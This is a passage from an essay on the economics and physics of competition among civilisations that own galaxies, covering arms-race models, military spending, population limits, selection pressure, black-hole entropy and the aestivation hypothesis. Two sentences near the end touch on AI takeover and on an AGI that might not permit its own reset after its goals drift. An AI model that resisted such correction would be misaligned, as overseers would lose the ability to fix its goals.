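| Many separate computing centres instead of one dense core | Building the centres | Slower communication, limits on the size of a mind |
| Sensors and sentries inside and far outside the galaxy | Building and placing them | Power and repairs |
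| Defensive lasers, and fleets to destroy intruding replicators | Construction | Repairs and patrols |
| Spare industry, switched off so that it gives off no heat | Construction | Upkeep of idle equipment |
| Retaliatory forces | Construction | Upkeep and concealment |

Most one-time safety measures seem to take few resources. Even taking a star apart uses only the energy in a few millionths of its mass. A civilisation without rivals might do it anyway, to stop the star from burning fuel while nobody uses the energy, so it may not count as competitive waste.

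Replacing the hardware doesn't seem to take much matter either. Suppose the sensors and lasers weigh as much as 100 Suns, roughly a billionth of the galaxy's stars and gas, and the owner replaces all of them every million years without recycling anything. Over the 150 billion years until groups of galaxies lose contact, the replacements would use about 0.015 per cent of the galaxy's stars and gas.

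Dodging could use much more. Millidge wants all large structures to change their orbits every few thousand years. A habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres per second every 5,000 years, using a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 5 per cent of the speed of light, would lose about three quarters of its mass in a billion years. An owner whose only enemies are in Andromeda can manage with far fewer changes, because the enemies' information is so old. With one change every million years, the habitat would lose about 0.7 per cent of its mass per billion years, but that still adds up to almost two thirds over 150 billion years.

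Course changes of 10 metres per second would reduce the long-run loss to about a tenth. Habitats could also reduce it by using spent fuel as propellant or letting lasers elsewhere push them. But nearby rivals have more recent information, so habitats within their reach have to change course more often.

An owner bears these burdens even in peacetime, because it can't wait for a threat to appear before scattering. A laser beam gives no warning, and the equipment that produces it, as Millidge points out, looks much like ordinary civilian infrastructure.

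### Soft targets

According to the objection to the 80 per cent estimate, the most efficient structures are too slow to dodge. If so, most of what an owner gives up for defence may be the benefit of structures it never builds, which a count of its sensors and lasers would leave out.

This loss could be large if an owner gave up black holes as an energy source because enemies can predict their positions. Matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy, by Ord's figure, while fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 per cent. An owner that used fusion instead would get about an eighth of the energy from the same matter, which alone would make d about 88 per cent.

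In Millidge's account, the owner avoids most of this loss by treating such power plants as expendable. It runs them for as long as they survive, beams the power to moving habitats and keeps enough hydrogen in reserve to live without them. While nobody attacks, it gives up little beyond the energy lost in transmission and the hydrogen it sets aside.

Minds are harder to treat as expendable. Millidge still allows "Jupiter brains", computers the size of giant planets, as long as they move unpredictably. Light crosses an object as wide as Jupiter in about half a second, so its parts can work closely together, but a signal between two such computers a light year apart takes a year. An owner that wants trillions of people to live separate lives would lose little from this arrangement, while one that wants a single enormous mind would lose a lot.

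That owner might protect one dense core with a shield. Millidge mentions this option for vital structures that can't move, but warns that the shield might use the mass of several Suns. The owner of a hundred billion stars could easily spare that much, but the owner of a single star could not. He also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but this probably wouldn't work. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out that the black hole's gravity would bend the beam and focus it on whatever was hiding there.

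### A model of arms without war

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how two peaceful owners can go on wasting resources. Each receives 1 unit of resources per period. A share φ (the Greek letter phi) of each owner's income is open to contest, and the rest is secure. One owner spends g on arms, the other spends g′, and they divide the contested total of 2φ in proportion to their spending. The first owner ends the period with

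U = (1 − φ) − g + 2φ × g / (g + g′)

As in the game of colonisation, each owner adds arms until one more unit would bring in no more than it costs. Both then spend

g = φ / 2

If 2 per cent of income is open to contest, each owner spends 1 per cent of its income on arms in every period. If all income is open to contest, each spends half. In both cases the owners spend equally, so neither takes any income from the other. Both would be better off if neither armed, but in the 2 per cent case, an owner that disarmed alone would save 1 per cent of its income and lose 2 per cent to its neighbour.

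Under defence dominance, a rival can get at only a little of what an owner holds, so φ is small, though not necessarily zero. Spending also depends on how much difference arms make, so we add r, the sensitivity to spending from the earlier colonisation game, and g becomes rφ/2. If r is 0.1, owners who could lose a fifth of their income would spend only 1 per cent of it on arms.

Owners can lower φ by making themselves harder to hit, for example by scattering. If scattering uses up 5 per cent of each owner's income, they gain from it only if it lowers φ by more than about 10 percentage points (with r at 1).

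### Do owners ever finish arming?

In this model, owners have to buy their arms again in every period. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, instead considers weapons that never wear out. In each period, two states choose whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender, so a large m favours defence. Both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none. They stop at one unit each if m is 3 and at three each if m is 1.5. By the same formula, they stop at eleven each if m is 1.1. If m is 1, the arms race never ends.

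If a large m describes war between galaxies, neighbours would do most of their arming once, then replace weapons as they wear out over billions of years. Upkeep in each period is then the size of the stable arsenal multiplied by the share of it that wears out. Neighbours who need eleven units each would use eleven times as many resources on upkeep as neighbours who need one.

Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* that arming to deter an attack also makes peace less attractive to the state that arms, which creates a feedback loop. A state that spends heavily on arms to keep the peace has less to lose from a war that might end that spending, so its rival needs still more arms to deter it.

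Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend Fearon's model and find that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then deter each other with few arms. As attack gets easier, they need more arms to keep the peace. States do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they need large arsenals to prevent wars, and any wars that happen are long and destructive. Millidge gives the defender only a small edge inside a galaxy, so keeping the peace there could take far more resources than it does between galaxies.

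When attackers have a very strong advantage over defenders, one side may win quickly and have nobody left to arm against. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Qin Shi Huang, who conquered all of China in nine years after more than two centuries of war between its states. They stress that a federation would be better, because it would remove the need for arms without a war.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Each divides its effort between using its resources and fighting to keep them or get more. Anarchy can be stable only if the returns to extra fighting diminish sharply and incomes stay above what participants need to survive. Otherwise, one party may come to dominate the others, or the system may dissolve into a formless condition that Hirshleifer calls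 "amorphy". The distance between galaxies probably meets the condition on fighting, because an attacker gains so little from extra effort. The physics that protects owners from conquest would then also preserve many independent owners, each with a reason to stay armed.

### What states on Earth pay

States claim nearly all the land on Earth and rarely conquer one another, but they still spend heavily on arms. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, puts the world total for 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of economic output. After inflation, that is 41 per cent more than in 2016. In the simple model with r = 1, an owner that spends 2.5 per cent of its income behaves as if 5 per cent of that income were open to contest.

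Military spending as a share of output varies widely between countries. According to SIPRI, Mexico spent 0.7 per cent and Switzerland 0.8 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for Russia and 40 per cent for Ukraine, which Russia has invaded. Algeria spent 8.8 per cent without a war on that scale, largely because of its long-standing tensions with Morocco, especially over Western Sahara. Low spending can also rise without any change in borders, as Germany's did between 2016 and 2025, from 1.1 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

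Disputed borders explain some of the difference. Gibler (2012) argues in *Territorial threats, standing armies, and state repression* that states enlarge their armies substantially when others threaten their territory. *Settled Borders and Regime Type* studies peaceful transfers of territory between states that left a border both accepted. These transfers removed the threat and led to demilitarisation. The study distinguishes this peace, based on mutual trust, from a mere absence of fighting. When the cosmic frontier closes, every star will have an owner, but neighbours may not accept the border between them. If they don't, Gibler's argument suggests they will stay armed.

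Some of this spending may buy little safety. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro find that higher military spending reduces conflict slightly but persistently over the long run, and that even sharp increases bring only modest gains in deterrence. But a government would have to work out which spending was unnecessary before cutting it, and a mistake could be fatal.

Earth is a poor guide to the share of resources needed for safety in space, and 2.5 per cent could be too high or too low. It may be far too high for an owner whose nearest rival is in another galaxy, because Earth's states are close together, keep inventing weapons and also use their armies against threats at home. It could be too low because it counts only government spending. The largest sacrifice for safety in space may be abandoning cities and power stations to live in moving habitats, which countries on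 Earth don't do. Countries also produce new output every year, while the owner of a galaxy draws on a fixed stock.

### What could bring the cost down?

Distance most reliably reduces the resources needed to stay safe. Cosmic expansion eventually brings φ down to zero between separate groups of galaxies, but owners within the same group would have to find other ways to reduce it.

Civilisations might need smaller arsenals if they can quickly detect a rival's build-up, as states do in Fearon's model. Light from Andromeda takes 2.5 million years to reach us, but an attack would take at least as long, so monitoring could still give warning. If a rival spends 1,000 years building a giant laser and then fires it, light from the start of construction reaches the victim 1,000 years before the beam does, whatever the distance. The harder problem is recognising what the rival is building.

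*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* notes that large industries are difficult to hide, since scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. But the heat doesn't show what an industry is for, and weapons in cold storage give off almost none. Retaliatory forces make their owner safer but add to this problem. Wiblin wants them to be invisible so that they survive a first strike, but then neighbours can't tell how large they are.

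Mature technology would remove another reason to keep extra defences. If everyone had already invented everything useful, no owner would need to prepare for a neighbour's new weapon. But to give up those defences, each owner would have to be confident that its neighbours had found nothing more. A civilisation that has made no discoveries for a million years has good evidence that its own science is complete, but it can't check what others have discovered in another galaxy.

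Owners could also share their outer defences. If 1,000 equal territories were packed into one large sphere, it would be about ten times as wide as a single territory and have about 100 times the surface area. If defence takes resources in proportion to surface area, each owner would need about a tenth as much for a shared perimeter as for a private one. This helps only against outsiders, because the owners inside the sphere are still close enough to attack each other.

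On Earth, a lower risk of war can also reverse some of the savings it brings. *International Conflict, Defense Spending, and the Size of Countries* argues that larger countries then break up, and the smaller ones that replace them pay more per head for defence. If a galaxy followed the same pattern, peace with its neighbours would divide it among more owners, each with its own borders to guard.

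## Does competition continue inside a claimed territory?

Securing a border against outsiders does not end rivalry among those inside it. In Millidge's account of intergalactic war, each galaxy has a single owner that plans and acts as a unit. Any real owner would consist of a vast number of parties spread over perhaps a hundred billion star systems.

Some of these parties may be factions that settled the galaxy together but agreed on little except keeping strangers out. Others may be descendants who reject what their ancestors wanted. Exact copies of a single mind are less likely to compete if they all want the same state of the world. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser can divide up the work, because none of them cares which one makes the paperclips. But if a mind wants things for itself, such as a long life or high rank, its copies have as much reason to compete as strangers do.

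A colony 50,000 light years from the capital has to wait 100,000 years for a reply, so it must make its own decisions. If its values change, the capital won't find out for 50,000 years.

### Numbers against territory

Expansion at a fixed speed can't keep pace with exponential growth, so crowding can begin long before a galaxy is full. Let P₀ be the starting population, D its doubling time, K the number of people one star can support, and ρ the number of stars per unit of volume. After a time t,

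population = P₀ × 2^(t/D)

room = K × ρ × (4/3)π(ct)³

Suppose 10 billion people start from Earth, spread at the speed of light and double their number every century. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. For K, we can use Arbital's figure of 10^25 human-equivalent lives per star and treat it as the number who can be alive at once.

| Years since the start | Population | Stars in reach | Room |
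|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^13 | 17 million | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 5,000 | 10^25 | 2 billion | 2 × 10^34 |
| 8,300 | 10^35 | 10 billion | 10^35 |
| 10,000 | 10^40 | 17 billion | 1.7 × 10^35 |

The population runs out of room after about 8,300 years, with most of the galaxy still unclaimed. If everyone had stayed around the Sun, they would have run out after about 5,000 years, so ten billion extra stars delay the limit by only 3,300 years.

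These figures are optimistic, because no ship flies at the speed of light and the galaxy is too thin to fill a sphere of that size with stars. If better technology let each star support a million times as many people, the limit would come only about 2,100 years later. Slower reproduction would delay it more. But even if the population doubled only every 1,000 years, people who could use all hundred billion stars from the first day would fill them in about 86,000 years, while the wave in the earlier example takes 300,000 years to cross the galaxy.

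Once people reach the limit, their numbers can't grow faster than their territory, which after t years expands by a fraction 3/t a year. After 8,300 years, that is 0.04 per cent a year, down from the population's earlier growth rate of 0.7 per cent. The rate keeps falling and reaches zero when the frontier closes. For population growth to slow this much, either people have fewer children and make fewer copies, or more of them die.

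### The dream time

Hanson uses similar arithmetic to argue that the wealth of recent centuries can't last. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calculates that income that doubled every century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so he concludes that economic growth must eventually slow.

Population growth might not slow when economic growth does. People in rich countries have fewer children, but some groups, such as the Hutterites (a communal Christian sect), grow much faster than the societies around them. Hanson expects such groups to outgrow the economy unless strong central controls prevent it. Income per person would then fall to near subsistence, the least that people need to survive and replace themselves. He calls our era a "dream time" because we are rich enough to act on false beliefs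 and impractical values without suffering much for it. He still expects our poorer descendants to be basically happy.

Fifteen years later, Hanson admitted on Overcoming Bias that he had not thought much about how painful a return to stronger selection might be. He has not dropped the idea, which also appears in a 2025 interview with him in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2009, agreed that Hanson's argument applies to flesh-and-blood lives, as opposed to vivid simulations, though he added some heartening caveats. Excluding simulations matters because much of a future galaxy's population might be software. If software minds count as people, Hanson's argument seems stronger for them, because copying a mind preserves its wish to be copied more reliably than parents pass on a wish for large families.

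*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways Hanson could be wrong. We don't fully understand physics or the nature of value, so economic growth might have no limit. People might adopt ideas that lead them to spend their resources on spreading those ideas instead of having children. Or wars, diseases and disasters might happen often enough to keep the population down. Only the first would end the competition. In the second, the competition would be between ideas instead of families, and in the third, people would stay rich because so many others die.

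A reader commenting under Hanson's post makes a better objection. The reader argues that those in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes them problems, so crowded, poor regions may exist alongside others where nobody wants to multiply or an authority prevents it. An owner who controls a whole galaxy would have the motive, and perhaps the means, to impose such limits. Hanson already makes an exception for strong central controls, so the dispute is largely about whether such controls would exist and last.

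Even if the controls fail, most people could be poor without the poor holding most of the resources. Suppose two families each own half a galaxy, with secure rights to it. One stays small, and the other multiplies until its members can barely survive. Nearly everyone alive is then poor, but the small family still has half the galaxy.

If the galaxy instead shares out income by headcount, each faction can gain at the others' expense by adding members. Extra members then work like arms in the earlier model of two peaceful owners. If a share φ of all income is divided in proportion to what each faction spends on growing, each of n equal factions spends

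g = φ × (n − 1) / n

If φ is 20 per cent, two factions each spend 10 per cent of their income on extra members, and ten factions each spend 18 per cent. In both cases, the factions end up with equal shares. Keeping every foreigner out does not reduce this spending, but secure property rights inside the border would.

### Burned and diverted resources

Selection can also cause a loss other than competitive waste. We can call resources *burned* if rivals lose them to competitive waste, and *diverted* if someone uses them fully, but for ends that selection has favoured and the founders would not have chosen.

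Suppose founders leave 100 units of resources to two lineages that share their aims. If each lineage uses 20 units to guard against the other, 60 are left for those aims. If neither guards against the other, but one gradually comes to care only about multiplying and ends up with 40 units, 60 are again left for the founders' aims.

A deal could help in the first case, because both lineages would gain if they stopped guarding. It would be much harder to reach in the second, because the multiplying lineage is content with how things are. Only burned resources count towards d, but someone who cares about the founders' aims loses just as much from diverted resources as from burned ones, so a low d doesn't guarantee that the settled phase goes well.

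Assadi's historical example, the spread of farming, is mostly a case of diversion. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they replaced. They used the land more fully, but to support a way of life that few people would have chosen.

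Assadi calls a future with this kind of history an evolutionary future, and it doesn't have to be a bad one. Selection can produce it by keeping an advantageous practice dominant forever, or by changing what people want. In the second case, a later generation that gained control of events would use that control to pursue values that competition had already shaped.

Modern life may lead us to underestimate this danger. Assadi points out that technology now changes so quickly that no practice stays advantageous long enough to spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to spread advantageous practices. Mature technology could therefore expose everyone inside the border to stronger selection, even if it also let owners drop some of their defences against each other's inventions, as suggested in the discussion of standing defences.

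### What selection could remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme form of diversion in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines minds that run as software and compete freely. In one scenario, they find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, as firms outsource their accounting. The economy remains complex and productive, but eventually nobody in it may be conscious. In another, the minds give up play, humour, love and art. Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved many of these behaviours partly to show off their abilities, and that future minds might find duller ways to prove theirs.

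Agents who still cared about such things could refuse to change, but they would be less efficient than their competitors. Bostrom's proposed remedy is a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker able to prevent threats to its rule. A singleton could change which behaviour brings success, so that agents who lead worthwhile lives no longer fall behind.

A small disadvantage can cost a lineage nearly all its relative share of territory if it lasts long enough. Suppose a lineage's taste for music reduces its holdings by 0.1 per cent per century relative to a rival's. If the two start out equal, it will have 37 per cent as much as the rival after 100,000 years, and less than a hundredth of one per cent as much after a million. This assumes that the losses accumulate, as they would if owners reinvested their surplus and bought each other's territory. A lineage that never sold its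 land and could defend it would be able to keep its taste for music without losing territory.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) argues that spare resources, physical limits and coordination have so far kept competition from destroying everything else people value, and that technology will weaken all of these protections. The blog Nintil replies that this is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are completely selfish, and the result could be different if they were only 95 per cent selfish. Some generosity would help people cooperate, but over a million years it will survive only if less generous people don't steadily outcompete generous ones.

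### Locusts within the border

In his talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would lose even if nobody had trouble coordinating. He starts from an optimistic idea he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how it uses them afterwards. The Eudaimonians in the earlier thought experiment follow this plan. People who want a gentle life wouldn't have to compete in person, either. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard, whose work is directed by the parents' values.

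Carlsmith's main counterexample is locusts. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip maximiser might agree to a truce to avoid the waste, but a locust would not. Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be at a disadvantage. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or use methods that cause suffering. They may have fragile people to protect, and they may devote more resources to keeping their values from drifting. Some bad values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

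Many of these disadvantages matter only if a rival can use its advantage to take somebody else's resources. An honest owner with secure territory loses nothing when its neighbour cheats a third party. But persuasion can spread without force, and locusts could arise in a galaxy that began with none. Carlsmith thinks competition pushes agents towards locust values, because wanting power for its own sake gives them an edge.

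He is unsure how bad a galaxy of locusts would be. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit each other, and any mind that intelligent may be conscious. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. He still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

The obvious response is to stop locusts from arising or growing strong. This might require a ban on creating them, or enforced limits on reproduction, new technology and weapons. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to the Greek god Cronus eating his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce such measures could be tyrannical or incompetent, and it might end learning and experiment. It might also fail, since selection works at many levels. He still concludes that the best futures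 would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

Assadi is similarly wary. He quotes Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnating might make it more stable. He also notes that if competitive pressure shapes history, we should doubt our ability to stop it.

### How likely is an escape?

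Assadi gives a formula for anyone who thinks that only his three safeguards could prevent an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. Suppose someone gives even odds of a world government and, without one, even odds of strong coordination. With Greenblatt's 80 per cent chance of defence dominance, the chance that all three safeguards are missing is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5 per cent. If defenders have only a 55 per cent chance of a strong advantage, as they might between neighbouring stars, it rises to about 11 per cent. These figures also assume that civilisation survives and that uncontrolled AI systems don't take over.

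Assadi suggests that the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may once have had a strong defensive advantage, because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. But such protection applies only between groups. A star system that could hold off all its neighbours might still contain several factions close enough to attack one another. Strong defences also conflict with central control, because defences that protect a peaceful colony from its neighbours would also protect a colony of locusts from the government.

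Forming a world government would not make it permanent. Assadi notes that if it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth remains habitable. A galaxy has far more time left.

### An owner that never changes its mind

The strongest reply is that an owner could prevent both burning and diversion by keeping its goals stable and copying them faithfully to every colony. Colonies that all wanted the same state of the world would have no reason to arm against each other, and there would be no differences between them for selection to act on.

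Assadi explains how artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than humans, might make this possible. Such a system wouldn't age or die, so it wouldn't hand power to successors who disagreed with it. It could use error correction to preserve very detailed information about what its founders valued. If its goals drifted anyway, someone might be able to reset it to an earlier state, provided they noticed the drift and the system allowed the reset.

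With enough colonies, even very rare failures will happen. Suppose each of a hundred billion star systems has a one in a trillion chance of abandoning the founders' goals in any million years. About one will then do so every 10 million years, or a hundred in a billion years. This may not matter much if each failure is independent. A single rebel system would be surrounded by loyal neighbours with far more resources, who could crush it if attack were easy at that range or contain it if defence were easy. The owner would still have to spend resources on watching and policing, which adds to d.

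Failures that strike many colonies at once are more dangerous. Identical systems have the same weaknesses, so an argument or hostile software that corrupts one might corrupt them all. An owner could guard against this by varying its colonies' designs, but then it would be harder to show that they all had the same goals.

Faithful copying also preserves only what the founders wrote down. Two colonies with identical instructions could still disagree about what they mean in a situation the founders never imagined, especially after 100,000 years of separate experience. If the instructions were mistaken, every colony would preserve the mistake. An owner could let its colonies learn and revise their goals, but it would need a way to tell improvement from drift.

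So the reply works fairly well for a galaxy that starts with one owner whose goals are impersonal and clearly stated. It works less well for a galaxy that several factions share, because stable goals would preserve the factions' quarrels along with their values. People who disagree today may change their minds, or their grandchildren may stop caring, but two factions with permanent and incompatible goals could still have the same reasons to guard against each other after a billion years.

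## What is left to fight over or threaten once borders are secure?

So far we have assumed that a star is worth roughly the same whoever owns it. Wei Dai has pointed out a reason to doubt this. Computers make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, which pushes entropy (disorder) into the surroundings. A civilisation that wants to do a lot of computing therefore needs somewhere to put a lot of entropy, and nothing can hold more entropy than a black hole of the same size.

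### Matter that is worth more in one place

Dai discussed the idea with Hanson on a mailing list in 1998. The most entropy that ordinary matter can hold grows in proportion to its mass, but a black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass:

capacity = b × M²

A black hole of M solar masses can hold about bM² bits, where b is about 1.5 × 10^77. Two holes of one solar mass each can hold 2b bits between them, while a single hole of two solar masses can hold 4b. Merging two equal holes therefore nearly doubles their capacity. Some energy is lost as gravitational waves, but *Does Heavy Baloney Violate the Second Law?* (Mike W., 2011), a physics question-and-answer page, explains that the loss is too small to cancel the gain.

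An owner can get most of the benefit of merging black holes within its own galaxy. Merging a hundred billion equal holes there would multiply their combined capacity a hundred billion times. Adding an equal neighbour's matter would then only double the capacity per star, though that is still a large prize for an owner who already has everything else.

It doesn't make a sure conquest more attractive, though. An attacker who is certain to win gains only if it ends the war with more mass than it started with, and that is true whether value grows with mass or with its square. What changes is the appeal of a gamble. Suppose two owners have one unit of mass each, and either could win a war that destroys a share w of everything they own. If the winner takes what is left, each can expect

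½ × (2 × (1 − w))² = 2 × (1 − w)²

Living apart gives each side a value of 1, so both would prefer war if it destroyed less than about 29 per cent of their combined mass. If value were proportional to mass, each could expect only 1 − w from a war that destroyed a fraction w of that mass, and neither would want to fight.

This gamble is a poor one under defence dominance because the attacker is likely to lose. Even if the war destroyed nothing, an attacker who loses everything in defeat would need at least a 25 per cent chance of winning to do better than staying at home. The owners would do better to combine their matter peacefully, which gives them a capacity of 4, or 2 each, and beats war however little the war destroys. Alternatively, one owner could sell its mass to the other. The buyer's capacity would rise from 1 to 4, so any price between 1 and 3 would leave both better off.

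Dai's forum post *Fair division of blackhole negentropy* discusses how partners might divide the gain in negentropy, which is the room a system still has for more entropy. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that gives each partner the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the partners could join. In one reader's example, Alice brings 3 units of mass, Bob brings 2, and the gain is the square of the total mass, or 25. If Alice goes first, she adds 9 and Bob adds 16. If Bob goes first, he adds 4 and Alice adds 21. On average, Alice adds 15 and Bob adds 10. Under a square law, the rule always gives shares in proportion to mass, so the partners could run the black hole like a company and issue shares according to the mass each contributes.

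Such a company would need a lot of trust. Matter put into a black hole can't be recovered in a useful form for an extremely long time, so distant partners would depend on whoever controls access to the hole.

Moving the matter uses up some of it, but the loss can be small within a gravitationally bound group of galaxies. A perfect rocket with an exhaust of light would use about 0.2 per cent of its mass to reach a thousandth of the speed of light and stop again. At that speed, the trip from Andromeda would take 2.5 billion years, a delay the owners could accept. Over longer distances, the matter has to move fast enough to overcome cosmic expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilisation could bring home 35 per cent of the matter within its reach if it already had settlers everywhere, and 7.7 per cent if the settlers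 first had to travel there. Neither figure accounts for the fuel needed to stop.

If a black hole's capacity grows with the square of its mass, gathering matter into one hole could still make sense even if over 90 per cent of it were lost on the way. The 7.7 per cent calculated to arrive has about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster (a very large grouping of galaxies). Combined in one hole, it would have about 200 times the total capacity of all the reachable matter left in separate holes of one supercluster each. This result depends on using gas and dark matter as fuel. Without that fuel, Sandberg and colleagues expect about a hundredth as much mass to arrive, which could wipe out the gain.

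Owners who can wait long enough may have no reason to merge. A black hole is a good place to put entropy because it is very cold, but the sky is cooling, and after about 520 billion years it will be colder than a black hole of a billion solar masses. Sandberg and colleagues expect the sky to level off at about 2.7 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. A black hole that cold would need the mass of about 2 × 10^22 Suns, roughly twice all the matter they count as reachable with probes at 0.99c. An owner who can wait for the sky to get that cold gets computing power roughly in proportion to the mass it owns, so a neighbour's matter is worth no more to it than to the neighbour.

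### Stockpiles for a colder universe

An owner who waits to use a stock of resources has to keep it safe in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues call this waiting strategy aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot season. They suggest it could explain why we see no aliens, who may have claimed their territory long ago and gone to sleep until the universe cools.

The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit:

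E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. The sky is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. If it cools to around 10^-30 degrees, the same energy pays for about 10^30 times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the mass-energy of the Earth alone could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe could today. They expect the sky to reach its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Quantum effects may make it sensible to wake much earlier, after about 270 billion years.

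A sleeping civilisation could wake to find latecomers in charge, so Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines on guard. The machines would keep out invaders, stop young civilisations from launching self-replicating probes, and prevent the sleeping civilisation's own members from starting early. The guards could last almost indefinitely if they slowly added backup copies. Sandberg and colleagues think they would need a minuscule amount of equipment.

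But over such a long wait, even a small guard can use up the whole stock. If it uses a fixed share g of the original stock each year, the share left after t years is 1 − g × t.

| Share used each year | Left after 270 billion years | Left after 1.4 trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-11 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10^-12 | 73% | Nothing |
| 10^-13 | 97% | 86% |
| 10^-14 | 99.7% | 98.6% |

At 10^-12 a year, the stock runs out after a trillion years, well before the sky stops cooling. The owner therefore has to wake earlier. The temperature of the sky halves about every 12 billion years, so the amount the owner can compute by waking after t years is proportional to

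(1 − g × t) × 2^(t / 12 billion)

The amount of computation the remaining stock can support peaks about 17 billion years before the stock runs out. By then the guard has used over 98 per cent of it. The owner still does better than if it had never slept, since the remaining 1.7 per cent can support almost 10^23 times as much computation as the whole stock could have at the start. But an owner with nobody to fear could have waited for the final temperature and done over ten million times as much computation as the guarded owner. Guarding the stock therefore wastes over 98 per cent of the matter and nearly all the computation the owner could have done with it.

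A guard that uses 10^-12 of the stock each year seems extravagant. For a galaxy of a hundred billion Suns, that is a tenth of a solar mass a year, which converted to energy equals the output of about 1.5 trillion Suns. Replacing 100 solar masses of sensors and lasers every million years, as in the earlier example, takes only 10^-15 of the stock a year, or 0.14 per cent over 1.4 trillion years. Moving the stock would use up far more. If all of it had to dodge and lost 0.7 per cent of its mass every billion years, only 15 per cent would be left after 270 billion years.

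How long a sleeper needs a guard depends on whether it shares its bound group with a rival. If it has the group to itself, it can dismiss the guard when the groups lose contact with one another, after 150 to 160 billion years. Even a guard that uses 10^-12 of the sleeper's resources a year will have used only about 15 or 16 per cent of them by then. A sleeper that shares its group with a rival has to keep its guard after that.

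Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that civilisations have no reason to sleep through this period. In their view, the resource that runs out is negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures, with the unwanted entropy going into the cold object, until both reach the same temperature. The universe is full of such temperature differences, and an owner loses nothing by using them up now. It gives up later computation only if it dumps entropy into the open sky too early.

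They accept that waiting is eventually worthwhile, but only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every difference within it. It would then have a uniformly warm store under a cooling sky. If the store is at 300 kelvin, then by their formula a civilisation running an engine between the store and the sky can erase about 1,000 times as many bits with the sky at 0.003 kelvin as with the sky at 3 kelvin. Using the store gradually as the sky cools gives hardly any of this benefit.

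If Bennett and colleagues are right, owners can live well for a very long time without keeping fresh fuel that thieves could take. But by their argument, rivals also have a reason to compete for inert matter, because an owner can make it into a box, trap some of the sky's radiation inside and put entropy there without losing control of it. The cooling of the sky is therefore an extra reason to seize everything within reach, including matter that would otherwise be worthless. On either account, an owner ends up with a stock that becomes more valuable the longer nobody touches it.

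The physics is uncertain on both sides. Very cold objects lose heat extremely slowly, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that near the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would take about 10^17 years to get rid of the entropy from one erasure. Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether waiting would still be beneficial in a more realistic model of the universe.

Sandberg and colleagues also suggest a way to protect a stock of resources without winning a battle. Its owner could threaten to destroy it before an invader arrived, leaving the invader nothing to gain. This deters anyone who wants the resources, but not someone who wants them destroyed.

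### Destroying what nobody can capture

The most extreme form of destruction is vacuum decay. Physicists describe empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it, including the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Our vacuum may be only metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but a lower-energy state exists. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, compares the change to that lower state to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. A small bubble collapses because making its surface takes more energy than its volume releases. Above a critical size, the balance reverses and the bubble grows.

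The bubble would spread at nearly the speed of light, so light from the event would arrive only just ahead of it, leaving almost no warning.

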